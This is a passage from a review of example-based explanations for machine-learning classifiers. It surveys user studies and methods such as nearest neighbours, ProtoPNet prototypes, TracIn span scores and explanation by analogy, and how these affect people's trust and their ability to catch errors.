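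The gain of five percentage points is only about two standard errors if the groups were the same size. The study also had no group without examples, so it can't show that either kind is better than no examples.

The formula for ranking typical examples takes only the predicted class from the image being explained. Unless an earlier step narrows the candidates, every image that the network classifies as a 5 therefore gets the same three examples. Such an explainer would do badly on the tests of distinguishability that Nematov and colleagues proposed, but a fixed set of clear examples may be exactly what someone who can't read the script needs.

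### Liking an explanation and learning from it

A chess experiment makes the lack of any difference in helpfulness or trust less surprising. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had people practise chess puzzles with a computer that recommended moves. One group got useful explanations, such as that a move attacks the king and rook at once. Another got empty ones, such as "This move is the most advantageous," and a third got none.

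Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups. On later puzzles without help, people who had read the useful explanations averaged 0.129 on a score that rewards speed and few mistakes, significantly higher than the 0.102 for people who had read the empty ones. The group without explanations averaged 0.110, which was not significantly lower than the score of the group with useful explanations. The researchers wrote these explanations as sentences rather than using training examples, and many test attempts were excluded because they were unfinished or careless. Still, the experiment suggests that a satisfaction survey can miss differences in how much explanations help people.

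More faithful explanations don't necessarily lead to better judgement either. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 200 people predicted how a system would classify artificial time series. The explanations resembled heatmaps and were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. Fewer people predicted well when the explanations were less correct, but even with fully correct ones, only some participants did well above chance. Some differences in correctness did not affect understanding. Automatic measures of faithfulness therefore need checking against people, as the relevance score does.

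### Nearest neighbours can excuse mistakes

Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020), in *Play MNIST For Me!*, ran two experiments with 349 people in total, using ordinary digits that everybody could read. Some participants saw each classification with its three nearest training images. Others saw three unrelated digits with their labels. Both groups rated how correct the classifications were on a scale from 1 to 5. These are the averages for classifications that were in fact wrong:

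| | With nearest neighbours | With unrelated digits |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (165 people) | 1.82 | 1.62 |
| Experiment 2 (184 people) | 1.40 | 1.24 |

The neighbours made wrong classifications seem more correct, by about 0.3 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.4 in the second. They had no reliable effect on ratings of correct classifications or on trust in the network. Trust depended on how many errors people saw.

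Kenny, Quinn and Keane had found the same pattern in an earlier experiment in which a fifth of the classifications were wrong. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) reports that, in work by Kenny and colleagues, people shown examples viewed the errors as "less incorrect".

Participants also rated how reasonable each classification was, and the examples had no consistent effect on those ratings. This suggests that the examples didn't make errors seem less wrong by making them understandable, even though, when the network read a 6 as a 0, the neighbours were 0s that looked like 6s. The examples made only a modest difference to how wrong the errors seemed, since people still rated them as clearly wrong. The difference might well be larger for images that people can't easily classify themselves.

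### Nearest neighbours against heatmaps

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people to decide whether to accept a model's answer, the judgement that matters most in practice. Participants saw photographs with a network's label and its confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three nearest training images from the predicted class. One experiment used everyday categories from ImageNet, and the other used 120 dog breeds.

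The network had classified a third of the photographs correctly and a third incorrectly. The remaining third were adversarial, which means that the researchers had made tiny changes to them so that the network would mislabel them. These are the shares of labels that people correctly accepted or rejected:

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
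| Heatmap (GradCAM) | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Heatmap (Extremal Perturbation) | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the main object, made without the network | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Nearest neighbours had the highest average score on ImageNet, significantly higher than GradCAM and the object map. On dogs, they did significantly worse than showing no explanation. If the three kinds of photograph were equally common, someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67% on dogs, which is higher than any group scored.

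Before each question, every participant saw three random training images that the network had confidently and correctly assigned to the predicted class. The results for the group that also saw nearest neighbours therefore show what close resemblance adds to ordinary examples of that class, though part of the effect could come from seeing six examples instead of three. This group did 3.6 points better on ImageNet than participants without nearest neighbours, but 4.5 points worse on dogs.

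Nguyen and colleagues' explanation is that neighbours help when people can see how they differ from the photograph. If the network calls a bee-eater a lorikeet, the nearest lorikeets have a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacks. But if it confuses two similar breeds of dog, the nearest neighbours look almost identical to the photograph, and someone who isn't a dog expert will accept the wrong label.

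The adversarial photographs caused much of the harm. When Nguyen and colleagues left them out and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice, people shown nearest neighbours judged 82.9% of the dogs correctly. This was better than any other group and slightly better than automatically accepting labels above a confidence threshold (81.1%). A designer who expects no deliberate attacks could reasonably prefer nearest neighbours. Nearest neighbours also did better than GradCAM (76.7% against 68.0%) in a follow-up with machine-learning researchers, though it had only 11 participants.

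The study also compared people's accuracy with three automatic scores that measure how well a heatmap locates the object. The highest correlation was 0.22, and most were close to 0. Nobody seems to have run the same check on the relevance score, which would mean correlating each explanation's score with the accuracy of the people who saw it.

### Do models and people see the same resemblance?

Some networks make their predictions by measuring similarity, which makes it easier to compare their similarity scores with people's judgements. ProtoPNet stores small patches of training images as prototypes, finds the part of a new image that best matches each prototype, and adds up the weighted similarities for each class. Because these similarities produce the prediction, the explanation can't be unfaithful in the way a separate nearest-neighbour search can, but it may still be hard to understand.

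*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested ProtoPNet, a related network, ProtoTree, and two heatmap methods with nearly 1,000 participants. People found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. When they saw explanations for four possible predictions, they picked the correct prediction only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate how similar ProtoPNet's matched patches looked and, for ProtoTree, to judge whether a prototype was present in the image. They report a gap between the networks' similarity scores and people's judgements, so an average of those scores would be an unreliable guide to whether people see a resemblance.

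*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects to the design of these tests on two grounds. People differ greatly when they rate something vague with a number, and the test of ProtoPNet hid the similarity scores and grouped prototypes by class, which is not how the network uses them. The first objection weakens the evidence from similarity ratings, but not from the task of choosing among four predictions, where participants gave no ratings. A fuller display might still have helped them in that task.

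Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) show in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that people and similarity scores can disagree in either direction. In one experiment, they took a photograph in which ProtoPNet had correctly matched a bird's head to a prototype of a head, and added noise too faint for people to notice. The network still named the right species, but it now matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with an even higher similarity score.

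In the other experiment, which involved no deliberate attack, Hoffmann and colleagues trained the network on photographs of 200 bird species, after heavily compressing the images of 100 of those species as JPEGs. Compression leaves traces that people barely notice. When a test photograph of one of these 100 species was left uncompressed, its similarity to the prototype dropped sharply, although the two versions looked alike. The network had apparently learned to use the traces to help identify the species.

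This is more worrying than the noise, because real collections often mix images from different sources. A hospital might compress scans from one clinic and not another. The similarity score would correctly reflect what the network had learned, but a doctor shown two matching patches of tissue would have no way of knowing that they matched because of compression.

Hoffmann and colleagues call for caution but accept that prototypes often give understandable explanations. They also found that training on altered images made the matches more robust but the model somewhat less accurate. The results mainly show that large disagreements are possible, and don't establish how common they are.

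### A similarity score for parts of a text

In *On Sample Based Explanation Methods for NLP*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2021) propose a relevance score that they say agrees better with human judgement than earlier tests do. They worked with models that identify the sentiment of a review towards one aspect, such as a restaurant's service. Usually only part of a review is about the service, so they compare short spans instead of whole texts.

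To represent a span, they embed the review twice, once complete and once with the span masked, and subtract:

emb(span) = emb(review) − emb(review without the span)

The score, which they call semantic agreement, is the average cosine similarity between the span in the explanandum and the spans in the top K training examples:

Sag = (1/K) Σ cos(emb(sₖ), emb(s))

This is the relevance score applied to parts of a text. Zhang and colleagues used it to compare influence functions with variants of TracIn that sample models close to the final one instead of using old checkpoints. Some of the variants also measure the influence of single spans. These are results for ten examples on one set of reviews, with the fraction of examples that had the right sentiment label:

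| Explainer | Semantic agreement | Same label |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.14 | 22% |
| TracIn variant, whole texts | 0.16 | 38% |
| TracIn variant, spans in training examples only | 0.23 | 9% |
| TracIn variant, spans in both texts | 0.24 | 78% |

The last two explainers have almost the same semantic agreement, but one nearly always returns examples with the wrong label. Zhang and colleagues conclude that matching labels is too simple a test and that semantic agreement reflects human judgement better. The opposite conclusion seems at least as natural, because praise for one restaurant's service is a poor explanation for calling a remark about another's service negative, and the average similarity did not reveal this problem.

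The paper reports no human ratings, so the claim about human judgement is untested. The main evidence for it is a worked example where the top-ranked review looks more closely related than those from other explainers. The embeddings also come from the model being explained, so, as with ProtoPNet, two texts may score as similar because of features that people wouldn't use to compare them.

### What if users can't see why two cases are similar?

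Hüllermeier argues that a user who can't understand why two cases count as similar will hardly accept one as an explanation of the other. Even a user who does understand may wonder how similar is similar enough. ProtoPNet illustrates the problem. If d is the distance between two embeddings and ε is a small constant, its similarity score is

log[(d + 1)/(d + ε)]

Hoffmann and colleagues describe a score of 4 as very high, but few users could guess that.

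Hüllermeier proposes explaining by analogy. Suppose a system gives a mathematics journal, d, a B when its manager had hoped for an A. If the system points to a similar journal rated B, the manager can reply that d is slightly better. An analogy instead compares d with three other journals, of which a and c are rated A and b is rated B. If d falls short of c in the same way as b falls short of a, the manager can see that a difference of this size is enough to lose the A.

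For a feature on a scale from 0 to 1, the strength of the analogy is

1 − |(a − b) − (c − d)|

when both differences have the same sign, and 0 otherwise. The total is the average over features. If a and b score 0.60 and 0.50 for citations, and c and d score 0.80 and 0.68, the differences are 0.10 and 0.12 and the strength is 0.98. This makes good use of a difference that ordinary similarity would try to minimise. But the user has to compare four cases instead of two, and Hüllermeier illustrates the idea without testing it on users.

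Another reply is to show which features make two cases similar. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (Meijer and Bos, 2025) does this for images. The method repeatedly hides random parts of one image and measures the distance between its embedding and that of a second image. It then compares which parts were hidden when the distance was largest and smallest, and produces a heatmap of the regions that bring the embeddings closer together or push them farther apart. For a bee and a fly, the heatmap would ideally show that the wings bring the embeddings closer together and the bee's stripes push them farther apart.

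Such a heatmap could expose a meaningless match, like the one between skin-cancer photographs that share only a ruler. However, Meijer and Bos tested the method with automatic measures and their own inspection, not with users. The heatmap explains the embedding, so it reveals nothing about the classifier if the embedding comes from an independent encoder.

Showing the matching parts may not be enough. ProtoPNet already does this, and participants in the study by Kim and colleagues still found many explanations of wrong predictions convincing. Showing the parts also wouldn't have helped with the JPEG traces, which affect the whole image and are almost invisible. The method is probably most useful when the misleading feature is a visible object in one place.

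### The case against similar cases

A broader objection is that similar cases don't explain a prediction at all. Dodge (2022) argues in *Position* that designers should avoid them unless the model is a nearest-neighbour classifier. Other models don't decide by looking up similar cases, so an explanation that suggests they do is misleading.

Sometimes the explanation contradicts the prediction. Dodge describes a system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend and justifies its predictions by showing how many people with identical features reoffended. In 16% of test cases, fewer than half of those people had the predicted outcome.

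Such a contradiction could be useful. Hüllermeier suggests showing users how the neighbours' labels are distributed, because mixed labels are a sign that the prediction is uncertain. This works only if the explainer searches every class. The explainers in the studies by Ford and Keane and by Nguyen and colleagues searched only the predicted class, which would hide that sign from users.

Dodge also argues that distance is a weak basis for connecting cases. A small change may reverse the decision for a case near the boundary between two decisions, but it makes no difference to a case far from that boundary. The data may also lack important features. For example, two drivers can have the same age and mileage but very different drinking habits, which an insurer's data may not record. Dodge accepts that missing features probably harm every kind of explanation, but expects them to do the most harm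 to explanations that rely on distance.

Dodge likes visual explanations, such as charts and heatmaps, but he also lists three kinds of written explanation that he thinks are better than similar cases. One kind gives the changes that would alter the decision, for example that a defendant with more prior convictions would have got a different prediction. This works well for a table with a few meaningful columns. It is harder to apply to a photograph, where the features are pixels. For photographs, a contrasting example from the other side of the decision boundary may serve the same purpose.

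Dodge also bases his case on users' preferences. In a study by Binns and colleagues and in one of his own, people rated case-based explanations as the least fair or appropriate of four kinds. One participant complained that the system had compared a defendant with only 22 others, little more than half of whom had reoffended. But these studies involved decisions about people's loans, insurance or liberty, where it may seem unjust to judge somebody by what others did. In the blood-alcohol study by Cunningham and colleagues, people preferred cases to rules. The Kannada and chess experiments also suggest that people's opinions of an explanation can be a poor guide to how well they use it.

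A study by van der Waa and colleagues, which Dodge also cites, is harder to answer. In it, explanations by example did not improve people's performance at a task, and seemed to persuade them to follow the system's advice even when it was wrong. This fits the finding that nearest neighbours make errors look more correct. Rule-based explanations had the same persuasive effect, so this isn't a reason to prefer them. The better results with typical Kannada digits suggest that the choice of examples matters, and that a designer should test an explainer on the model's mistakes as well as its successes.

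Finally, the explainer needs access to the training data and permission to show it. This can rule out examples from medical records, since even an anonymous record may identify a patient. *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using an image generator to create pictures that strongly activate particular features of a network. Its user study sensibly measures two of the outcomes above separately. People rated how similar the pictures looked to the input image, and chose which of several explanations matched it. They chose correctly 73% of the time on ImageNet, significantly more often than chance. But because the pictures are not training examples, they can show what the network responds to but not which training examples it learned this from.
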